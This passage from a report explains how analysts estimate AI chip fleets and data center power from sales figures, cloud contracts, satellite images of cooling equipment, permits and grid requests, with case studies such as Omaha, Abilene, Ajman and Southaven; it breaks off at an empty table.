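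Official sales figures can't set an upper limit on the number of chips held by a company that buys smuggled ones. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, while its median estimate for Nvidia chips sold there legally since 2022 is 400,000. Sellers record the smuggled chips as belonging to someone else. Epoch assumes that none of them came from the fleets of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

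Fleet totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of the new chips, because Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, in 2026.

### Reading a cloud contract

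For a laboratory that rents, the equivalent of a sales record is a contract with a cloud company. The useful terms are the value, the start and end dates, the capacity in gigawatts, the chip type and the site, but companies seldom publish all of them. With a value and a duration, the conversion is:

**chips = payment per year ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)**

Meta's 2025 agreement with CoreWeave is worth $14.2 billion and runs through the end of 2031. Epoch AI treats this as $2.3 billion a year. A SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 gives typical rental prices for each kind of chip, so the contract could pay for any of these fleets:

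| Chip | Price per hour | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | $1.30 | 202,000 | 202,000 |
| H200 | $1.60 | 164,000 | 164,000 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | $3.30 | 80,000 | 201,000 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | $3.96 | 66,000 | 168,000 |

The number of chips varies by a factor of three depending on the chip type, but the computing capacity varies by only about 20 percent, because customers pay roughly in proportion to performance. An analyst can therefore estimate the capacity fairly well without knowing the chip type. In this case, the chips are probably Blackwells, because CoreWeave's chief executive said the capacity would come online in 2026, and the company had been installing Blackwells since early 2025.

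The table assumes that Meta pays the same amount every year, pays for every hour whether or not it uses the chips, and spends the whole sum on renting chips at the surveyed prices. If most of the payments fall in the five years from 2027 to 2031, the annual amount is $2.8 billion. Meta may also pay less than the surveyed price because its contract is unusually long, and Epoch's range goes down to $1.20 per H100e-hour. Together, these two changes would raise the number of GB200s to about 107,000. If the chips are Blackwells, a reasonable range is therefore 66,000 to 107,000 GPUs. The range would be lower if part of the money pays for storage or other services.

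None of these figures gives the number of chips when the two companies signed. CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Its quarterly filing attributed 45 percent to one customer, 20 percent to another, and no more than 10 percent to anyone else. Epoch AI considers the two large customers almost certain to be Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was paying at most $800 million a year, enough for about 28,000 GB200s. Crediting Meta with the full 80,000 at that point would have overstated its chips by nearly a factor of three.

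The same method gives much weaker results when the contract's duration is unknown. Meta reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $20 billion over an unknown period, though neither company has confirmed it. That would pay for about 115,000 GB200s over six years, or twice as many over three. Options cause a similar problem because they give a customer the right to buy more capacity later, so they belong in a separate column from the committed amount until the customer uses them. Even firm orders can change. Nvidia's customers canceled or delayed some early GB200 orders because the racks overheated.

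An analyst can convert a contract stated in gigawatts into a number of chips without knowing the rental price, but has to know what the gigawatts measure and which chips will use them. For OpenAI, there is evidence on both power and spending. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e. From OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year, Epoch gets 1.64 million, or 6 percent less. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. The spending estimate depends heavily on how the fleet grew during the year, because the analyst has to convert a year's spending into a rate for the last day.

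Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI, but an OpenAI memo to investors put its capacity at 1.4 GW, 74 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many TPUs and Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. The 1.4 GW figure is also a competitor's estimate, and Epoch uses it but allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

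### Resale and double counting

Cloud companies rent from one another. Microsoft is almost certainly CoreWeave's biggest customer, and it rents out some of the capacity it gets from companies like CoreWeave to its own customers. An analyst who adds up announcements could therefore count the same GPU three times, in CoreWeave's fleet, in Microsoft's contract with CoreWeave, and in a third company's contract with Microsoft. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent capacity to Meta, but it also pays SpaceX for capacity at SpaceX's sites. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of them back for its own cloud service.

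State of AI Report lists owners and renters separately, which avoids double counting as long as rental contracts add nothing to the owners' totals. A count of who can use the chips should assign each chip to the last company in the rental chain and subtract it from the capacity of every company before it.

### How complete the site records are

Sales totals also show how much of the world's hardware is missing from the lists of clusters and data centers. Pilz and colleagues estimated the coverage of the GPU Clusters dataset by comparing the number of chips in it with public estimates of how many existed at the end of 2024 or in early 2025.

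| Group | Public estimate | In the dataset | Stated coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 830,000 | 20 to 37% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| Meta | 350,000 H100s | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000 to 855,000 H100s | 118,000 | 14 to 25% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 Hoppers | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple | 180,000 H100s | None | 0% |

The overall estimate of 10 to 20 percent is based on these comparisons, but the arithmetic behind some of the percentages is rough. The 830,000 H100s and H200s are 18 to 33 percent of the public estimate, slightly less than the paper states. Its summary gives 10 percent for Amazon's cloud business, but its breakdown by company lists no H100s for that business.

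Some of the public estimates are also weak. The estimate of 350,000 for Meta is close to the number of Hoppers that Meta planned in January 2024 to buy that year, but Meta never confirmed the purchases. Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000 that year. If that is correct, and Meta had few older H100s, the dataset covered up to two thirds of Meta's fleet instead of 43 percent.

Coverage was better for the clusters that matter most for frontier models. The dataset had a matching system for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, though Pilz and colleagues found official confirmation for only a third of the runs. The missing chips are therefore more likely to be in smaller or less publicized systems than in the best-known training clusters.

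The data centers hub covers considerably more. Epoch AI estimates that it included 45 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably data centers below 100 MW, which are numerous but attract less attention. The hub also mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024.

Adding sites has not raised the percentage much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent in September 2026, when the hub had 86 sites. The hub has since grown to 96 sites. The world's total computing power was also growing, with that of newly sold chips doubling every nine months.

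Sales data is a valid check on site records only when the two are independent, and for some companies they are not. Epoch's figure for xAI's fleet comes from its own estimates of the Memphis sites, so comparing the two would show perfect coverage even if the site records were incomplete. Its figures for Amazon also draw partly on site data. When Epoch uses ownership data to guess which chips a site contains, it leaves out any ownership data that came from the sites.

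A fleet total doesn't show where the chips are or what they are used for. Oracle's estimated share of Nvidia's sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100 equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. Estimating that about 250,000 of them were installed at Abilene by September required evidence from the site, and Oracle's purchases don't show where the rest went. Customs records can narrow the search only to a country. A fleet total is also a very loose upper limit on the size of any one training run, even when the total is well known. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, less than 5 percent of the 350,000 it had by the end of that year, according to public estimates.

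## Satellite and aerial images of data centers

Satellite and aerial photographs are the most widely available evidence about individual sites. The chips are indoors, so analysts use the equipment outside a building to estimate how much power the chips could draw.

Cooling equipment is the most useful part of these images. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in one NVL72 rack use over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI chips. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the machinery that removes the heat is so big that most owners put it outdoors.

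### Finding a site

Epoch's staff usually learn of a site from text, such as company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then look for its exact location in images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for large areas of freshly cleared land. The buildings on one of these areas looked like Amazon's in Indiana, so the staff recognized them. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When images alone aren't enough, they use AI tools to look for a document with the address.

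These searches covered a county and a business park, and searching a whole country would be much harder. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that it may not be feasible to find even very large data centers without knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. The analyst had worked on Epoch's hub, so the study is not a fully independent check on Epoch's methods.

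What an analyst can see depends on the resolution, which is the width of the ground that one pixel covers.

| Resolution | Typical source | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | Sentinel-2, a European satellite program with free images | Land clearing, new buildings, finished roofs |
| 50 centimeters or finer | Commercial satellites, Google Earth | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
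| 30 centimeters or finer | The best commercial satellites, aircraft | The number of fans on each cooling unit |

A large cooling fan, 5.5 meters in diameter, is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel but about 18 pixels wide at a resolution of 30 centimeters. Sentinel-2 is still useful because it photographs the same place often and its images are free. An analyst can use them to follow construction, then buy a sharper image when there is equipment to count. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single recent one can cost thousands. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but the user can't choose when they were taken. Clouds can hide a site from any of these satellites.

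### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data centers and warehouses are both large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features that warehouses and factories rarely share:

- **Cooling units** stand around the building or on its roof. They are rectangular, with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are plain boxes in neat rows along the walls. They have no visible fans, though their exhaust stacks may stick up.
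- **A substation** connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually a gray slab with transformers and cables in the open.

A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Some data centers have gas turbines as well as backup generators. The turbines are larger and have cylindrical exhaust stacks that look like circles from above.

These features vary between countries and companies. Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it, and some in the United Arab Emirates are indoors because of the heat. A substation next to a data center may also serve a different customer.

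Even a correctly identified data center may not contain AI chips. Epoch AI had assumed that all the buildings it attributed to Meta's Prometheus were for AI. An industry expert then told its staff that one tent-like building was not, and that five conventional data centers were not the ones where Meta had installed 129,000 H100s. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed all six buildings, which lowered its estimate of the finished site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

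### Dating construction and operation

A series of images can show when workers cleared the land, laid the foundations, put up the steel frame, finished the roof and installed the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images from the foundation stage might show how many rows of racks the building will hold, because no roof blocks the view yet.

The date the chips start working is harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Google's Omaha data center began operating in April 2024, mainly because the roof had been finished for six months and the equipment outside had looked complete for five. The second building had three of its cooling towers in July 2024 and seemed finished in November, eight months after its roof was completed, but Epoch's staff were not confident that it was operating until the following April. An image of the third building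 from May 2026 showed only minor work remaining, so they estimated that it would start operating at the end of June.

Working cooling equipment is better evidence that a data center is operating. Evaporative cooling towers give off water vapor, and Epoch AI used vapor in a January 2026 image to confirm that four buildings at one site were operating. Vapor is harder to see in warm, dry air, so its absence proves little. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* reports that a drone photographed spinning fans on the cooling towers at Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma. Satellite images can also show spinning fans, because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment and a moving blade leaves colored traces. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites such traces as evidence that a building in Inner Mongolia was operating in August 2026.

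Heat is another possible sign. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, and the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 meters should be fine enough to distinguish a warm building from its neighbors. The Federation of American Scientists recommends studying such images but has not yet tested them on data centers.

None of these signs shows how much of a building is in use. Epoch AI had expected Abilene to have 600 MW operating by 1 April 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operating, so Epoch AI moved its estimated date for 600 MW to late May and its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

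### From fans to megawatts

Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment because a data center has to remove heat about as fast as it uses electricity. The calculation has four steps.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling. An evaporative cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of the warm water from the building, usually with a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine whose many small fans blow outside air over hot coils. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.

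The analyst then counts the fans on each unit and measures their diameter and the unit's floor area. A statistical model estimates each unit's cooling capacity from these measurements. Epoch fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with separate versions for chillers and cooling towers.

Finally, the analyst counts the units and calculates the IT power:

**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

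Multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives the facility power. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

### The check at Omaha

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. Epoch's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states how much water the towers can handle, which allows a comparison:

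1. The permit gives a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute.
2. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute equals one "cooling tower ton", so the towers have a capacity of 48,160 tons.
3. One such ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts.
4. The total is about 211.7 MW.

The model's result is only 0.6 percent lower. But 211.7 MW is a nominal rating calculated from water flow, and nobody measured the heat. By convention, the calculation assumes that each tower cools the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If the drop were 12 degrees, the same flow would carry away 254 MW.

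The match also doesn't confirm Epoch AI's figure for the building's IT power. The overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2 assumed for Google, so Epoch's formula would give 175 to 211 MW of IT power. But Epoch lists only 79 MW for each building at Omaha, and its summary of the site doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or planned for chips that use more power. Applying the formula directly to all three buildings would give 2.2 to 2.7 times the IT power that Epoch lists, and would overstate the number of chips in proportion.

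The Omaha figures also affect estimates for other sites. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* lists 237 MW for three buildings in Iowa, again 79 MW each, although the towers there vary slightly in model and the third building's are farther apart. For another site, Epoch AI cites the Omaha permit because it considers the two data centers similar. If 79 MW is wrong for Omaha, it may well be wrong for these sites too, and comparing the sites would not reveal the mistake.

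### How accurate the cooling model is

A cooling unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on the weather, the water temperature and the speed of its fans, and a still image shows none of these reliably. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be up to twice or as little as half of what the model predicts. Epoch AI reports smaller errors in practice:

| Test | Result |
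|---|---|
| Sites with a known cooling capacity (two cases) | "Near-perfect" estimates |
| Sites with another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count | Estimates between 77 and 118 percent of the reference |
| Epoch's estimate of its typical error | Within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power 80 percent of the time |

The results in the first two rows are probably too favorable, because Epoch's staff adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data, which reduced the largest error. Some of the reference values are also estimates. The factor of 1.4 is therefore a better guide for a new site. If Epoch puts a site at 200 MW, the true value should be between 143 and 280 MW in four cases out of five.

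Other evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch compared six estimates of facility power per building, based on sources including cooling equipment, a chip-based calculation and direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

The worst known error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch's staff mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which only blow air over a coil and so remove much less heat than evaporative towers with fans of the same size. The mistake was noticeable because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but at a smaller site the same mistake might produce a believable estimate.

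Analysts can't assume that a company uses only one type of cooling, even at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Red Oak* reports that one building at Google's site in Red Oak, Texas, has dry coolers, which do not evaporate water, and another has Google's usual evaporative towers. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover them. Each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and estimates for them need other evidence, such as permits for backup generators. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power per rack.

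### Announced and observed dates at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists compared a series of images of Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the company's announced plans. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total, with a footprint of 100,000 square meters.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | – | Two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units |
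| 14 October 2024 | – | The outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| 15 October 2024 | Ground broken, operation by the third quarter of 2025, completion within 15 months | – |
| 16 November 2024 | – | Early stages of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | – | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground in the east |
| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete, "initial project phase" due in December 2026 | – |
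| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | – | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | – | Steel nearly complete, but still missing from the eastern end |
| 13 November 2025 | – | Roof well advanced |

The images support Khazna's claim to have broken ground, and a free 10-meter image was enough to check it. They contradict its claim about "steel structures", if the term has its ordinary meaning, because the eastern end still had no steel in August, four months after the announcement. The image from 3 April isn't enough to show this, since it was taken 18 days before the claim. The Federation's analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the term.

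The first completion date, in the third quarter of 2025, was also unrealistic. It was less than 12 months after Khazna's October 2024 announcement, and data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The revised date of December 2026 allows 26 months. A reader who relied on the announcement would have counted 100 MW of capacity at a site that did not yet have a finished roof.

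### Substations, turbines and cooling at Colossus

For its other case, the Federation of American Scientists tested how many features an analyst could identify in an image of xAI's first Memphis site taken on 19 October 2025. The image shows three substations. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a satellite image marking two of them, an existing 8 MW substation in the northeast and a planned 150 MW one in the northwest. The third, in the southeast, is about the same size as the northwestern one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

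This is consistent with the utility's May 2025 report that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. The utility was building another substation, which it expected to deliver a further 150 MW that fall. The agreement is a weak test of the method because the utility had published the figures five months before the image was taken. The comparison also depended on knowing the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

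Counting the gas turbines was more informative. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a chartered airplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The October satellite image shows 12. The analyst thinks a satellite image could also have revealed the original excess.

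Epoch's estimates from cooling were the least precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published figure of 300 MW. The image also shows what are probably mobile containers on an unpaved lot. They suggest that work was continuing more than a year after the site opened, so an estimate from one image can soon be out of date.

### The objection that images don't show chips

In late 2024, Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, and Konstantin Pilz, the lead author of the supercomputer study, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or the site's power consumption from an image.

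The Federation's analyst concedes that cameras can't see GPUs through a roof, but says images are still valuable for checking construction progress, verifying visible equipment and roughly estimating capacity. These uses are more modest than the one Heim and Pilz questioned. Someone could accept both positions and use images to learn whether Khazna's building exists, but not how many chips it holds.

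On power, later work has partly answered the objection. Epoch's cooling model gives a usable estimate of how much power a site could draw, though not of how much it does draw. On chips, the objection still holds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows how little a power estimate settles. On 6 November 2026, Epoch revised its entry for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China:

| | Before | After |
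|---|---|---|
| Power | 199 MW | 197 MW |
| Computing capacity | 97,000 H100e | 53,000 H100e |
| Assumed chips | 100,700 Ascend 910C | 83,600 Nvidia H20, 33,300 Ascend 910B, 33,100 Ascend 950PR, 22,800 Ascend 910C |

The Ascends are Huawei's own chips. Epoch's estimate of the power fell by 1 percent and its estimate of the computing capacity by 45 percent, almost entirely because Epoch changed its assumption about which chips were inside. To convert megawatts into chips, an analyst needs evidence about what the owner bought and which chips were available when the building opened.

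### What the Harvard study measured

A much larger survey, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), estimated that 403 very large American data centers used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity from May 2024 to April 2025. The middle estimate of 82 TWh is about 1.8 percent of the country's electricity consumption. The Harvard-led study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026.

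In Harvard's press release, Mara Brownstein writes that the researchers "used satellite imagery to build a list" of the sites. The preprint describes a smaller role for the images. The researchers got a list of 675 data centers from Baxtel, a commercial data provider where one of them works. They placed each address on a map, matched it to a building outline in OpenStreetMap, a public mapping database, and checked aerial images to see whether the building could plausibly be a large data center. They could match and measure 403 of them. Baxtel had supplied the power capacity of 397 of these, and the researchers estimated the other six from floor area, climate and grid region, rather than by counting fans or cooling units.

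They then calculated the electricity use of each building:

**annual electricity = facility power capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor**

A building's load factor is the average share of its capacity that it draws. The 403 buildings had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, or about 16.1 GW in total, which would be 141 TWh a year at full load. Guidi and colleagues used load factors of 0.48, 0.58, 0.663 and 0.70, and these produce the whole range from 68 to 99 TWh. The range therefore doesn't account for errors in Baxtel's capacities or the electricity used by sites missing from the list.

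The missing sites probably matter. The researchers estimate that their sample covers 56 to 82 percent of the electricity used by large American data centers, based on figures from the International Energy Agency. Grist, an environmental news outlet, points out that the study's 142 buildings in Virginia used about 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state, while the utility Dominion Energy estimates that data centers bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Dominion serves only part of the state and its figure covers a later period and includes smaller data centers. But an incomplete list would produce a gap in this direction.

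The study provides only a loose upper limit on AI hardware, because AI chips in these buildings can't have used more electricity than the buildings did. Guidi and colleagues had no data on what each building was for, so a 40 MW data center full of ordinary web servers and one full of GPUs look the same in their results. The study period also ended before many of the largest AI sites opened. Epoch AI puts the 99 sites now in its hub at 20.4 GW of facility power, an average of about 206 MW per site, though Epoch counts whole campuses and the Harvard list mostly counts buildings.

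Floor area wouldn't reliably separate the two kinds of data center either. The 403 buildings average about 1,600 watts per square meter, but even among those in the study's "hot summer" climate group, the middle half ranges from 1,160 to 2,100. On that basis, an analyst could put a 25,000-square-meter building anywhere from 29 to 53 MW, and half of such buildings would fall outside that range. Outsiders also can't look up a particular site in the study, because a data agreement prevents the researchers from releasing the buildings' names and coordinates.

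## Permits, grid connection requests and on-site power plants

Before a company can build and power a data center, it has to describe the project to several government bodies and usually to a utility. Many of these filings are public. They can reveal facts that images don't show, such as a generator's rating or an owner's name, and some appear before anyone has cleared the land. Most describe what a company plans or has permission to build, so an analyst still has to find out how much of it has been built.

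### What each document contains

| Document | Who files it | When | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit application | Site owner or power plant developer, with an environmental regulator | Normally before installing generators or turbines | Number and rating of generators, site plans |
| Building permit application | Owner or builder, with a city, county or state | Before construction | Address, number of buildings, often the owner |
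| Water or stormwater permit application | Owner or builder, with an environmental regulator | Before using large amounts of water or disturbing the ground | Water flow, area of the works |
| Tax abatement agreement | Developer and local government | Usually before construction | Promised investment, schedule |
| Utility commission filing | Utility, with a state regulator | When it needs approval to serve a large customer | Contracted power, new power plants and lines |
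| Interconnection request | Developer, with a utility or grid operator | Often years before the site needs power | Requested megawatts, location, start date |
| Load report | Grid operator | At intervals | New large customers or regional totals |

Air permits are usually the most informative. According to Epoch AI, data centers normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. Sites that burn gas in turbines need one too. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Approval allows the company to install the listed equipment but doesn't require it to.

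Water permits can help analysts estimate cooling, as the permitted flow through Google's towers at Omaha did. A stormwater permit, which requires a builder to stop rain from washing debris and chemicals off the site, gives the earliest date work could legally start, but builders don't always wait for it. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that MZX Tech, a SpaceX subsidiary, had begun work on about 30 acres in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits it needed, which state inspectors confirmed in July 2026. Work on one of the two properties seemed to have started around the beginning of the year, so an analyst who dated it from a new permit would be at least six months late.

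In a tax abatement agreement, a local government lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment. Epoch AI used one to research Crusoe's Goodnight data center. If the agreement gives only a sum of money, an analyst can use it to estimate the data center's power, but has to know whether the sum includes the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. SpaceX's planned data center in Southaven has a $20 billion price, which would pay for about 530 MW of IT power if it includes the servers, or about 1,700 MW if it covers only construction.

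A utility's filing with a state commission is stronger evidence than a developer's request, because the utility has usually agreed to serve the customer by then. The public version may leave out the customer's name. Load reports are broader; for example, MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported new loads in 2024 that included many large data centers.

### From generators to megawatts

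For a site with backup generators, the basic calculation is:

**planned load = (number of generators − spares) × rating of each generator**

The result is facility power, because the generators also have to run the cooling equipment. The calculation works only if the generators are meant to run the whole site when the main supply fails. Epoch AI reports that owners often size backup generators for the full peak load, but sometimes install much less capacity, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

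One likely reason is that training can survive an interruption. Developers regularly save the model's parameters, so after a power cut they lose only the work done since the last save. The owner might therefore back up only the storage, the network and some of the cooling. Full backup for a gigawatt would also take more than 300 diesel generators of 3 MW each, which would be expensive and make the air permit harder to get. If a 1,000 MW site had backup for only 200 MW, the formula would understate its load by a factor of five.

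When gas turbines are the main supply, the same calculation can overstate the load. In January 2026, Texas issued an air permit for GW Ranch, a gas plant that the developer Pacifico Energy planned in Pecos County to power a data center campus. Cleanview's *Scoop*, an article from a company that sells data on energy projects, gives enough detail to work through the permit:

1. The permit lists 35 turbines with a combined nameplate capacity, or maximum rated output, of 7.65 GW. That is an average of 219 MW each.
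2. It also gives a nominal delivered output of 5 GW, which is the full output of about 23 turbines.
3. The difference of 2.65 GW, or about 12 turbines, probably allows for spares, maintenance and the lower output of gas turbines in hot weather.
4. At Epoch's default peak PUE for Amazon (1.2), 5 GW would support about 4.2 GW of IT power.

Starting from the nameplate capacity would give 6.4 GW of IT power, which is 53 percent higher. Cleanview added a clarification to its article to explain the two figures, but most news coverage used the larger one.

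The permit's emissions limit is no better a guide to the load. It allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. If the plant delivered 5 GW around the clock, that would be 0.75 tons per megawatt-hour, more than gas turbines normally emit. At 7.65 GW it would be 0.49 tons, which is typical for gas. The limit therefore seems to be based on nearly all the turbines running at full power all year, and Cleanview notes that companies rarely emit as much as their permits allow.

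Some plants will also supply customers other than the data center. AFP's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers* (2026) mentions a 9.2 GW plant planned in Ohio that would feed both the grid and a data center, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the data center's load.

### How filings led to Amazon

The air permit records for GW Ranch gave the plant's location and size, but the public did not know who would use the electricity. In August 2026, Amazon filed three construction permits with the state of Texas for data center buildings, with work due to begin immediately. Cleanview's staff searched satellite images for the project and found newly cleared land at the site described in the air permit records. They asked Amazon, which confirmed it had acquired the site and planned to buy power from the plant.

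AFP reported Amazon's confirmation on 8 August, and Webb (2026) covered it for the trade publication E&E News in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. The identification is therefore about as secure as public evidence allows, but it is little help in estimating current computing capacity because Amazon was only starting to build.

The search took a few hours, according to Cleanview, but only because its staff had spent two and a half years collecting records on other projects. Amazon's use of its own name also helped. The filings for xAI's power plant in Southaven involve MZX Tech, so someone who searched a permit database for "xAI" or "SpaceX" could easily miss them.

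### Requests to connect to the grid

A grid connection involves four amounts of power. The developer requests one amount, and the utility may contract to deliver less, or to deliver it in stages. The energized amount is what the site can draw through equipment the utility has already connected and switched on. The drawn amount is what the site uses. A developer may request power years before the site uses any, and the site may never be built.

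The gap is especially large in Texas, where ERCOT operates most of the state's grid. By early 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for 233 GW, nearly four times as much as 14 months earlier (BIC Magazine, *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*). The total was 438 GW in June, nearly 89 percent of it for data centers (Texas Energy Report, *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users*, 2026), and about 474 GW by August (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). The Texas grid's record demand is 85.5 GW. If data centers still accounted for 89 percent of the requests in August, their share was about twenty times the combined facility power of all the sites in Epoch's hub, which covers the whole world.

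Much of this demand is speculative. To join the queue, a company only had to fill out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Some applicants have no financing and hope to profit from the demand for sites. Others apply for several locations and intend to build at whichever is best, so a developer with five requests for 1 GW each may want only 1 GW in total.

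In April 2026, ERCOT used grid connection requests to produce a preliminary forecast of 368 GW of peak demand in 2032, more than four times the record. It considers the figure wrong because so many data centers have requested connections prematurely.

Texas has tried to filter out weaker projects. A state law, Senate Bill 6, requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests. The disclosure will probably help more than the fee, which is tiny compared with the roughly $30 billion Epoch AI estimates for a data center with a gigawatt of facility power. In June 2026, the state's utility commission also approved a process in which ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more in groups. The first group, Batch Zero, is for projects that already have land and financing, so a place in it is much better evidence than a place in the general queue.

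ERCOT had planned to tell applicants in August how it had classified their projects, but it delayed the process after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center's grid connection request. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that applicants who fail to disclose their ownership, finances and water use could lose access to the grid. These disclosures could reveal who is behind many anonymous projects, but only if regulators publish them.

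### The turbines at Southaven

A site that generates its own power may never appear in a grid operator's records. In Texas, sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though they may have to register with the utility commission. GW Ranch will be off the grid at first, but Amazon plans to connect it later. An analyst who then added the campus's grid request to the output of its power plant might count the same load twice. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a data center entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for years.

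The main power plant for xAI's Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the chips in Memphis. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time. An analyst who looked only at the Memphis utility's figures would miss all of this power. Epoch AI suggested that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval, Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale*.

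Mississippi's air permits didn't cover the turbines either. In July 2025, the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile and would each stay for less than 12 months. Outsiders therefore had no permit application listing the equipment, and the first public counts were too low. The figures below come from Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), Gaffney, and Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*.

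| Date | Origin of the count | Turbines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
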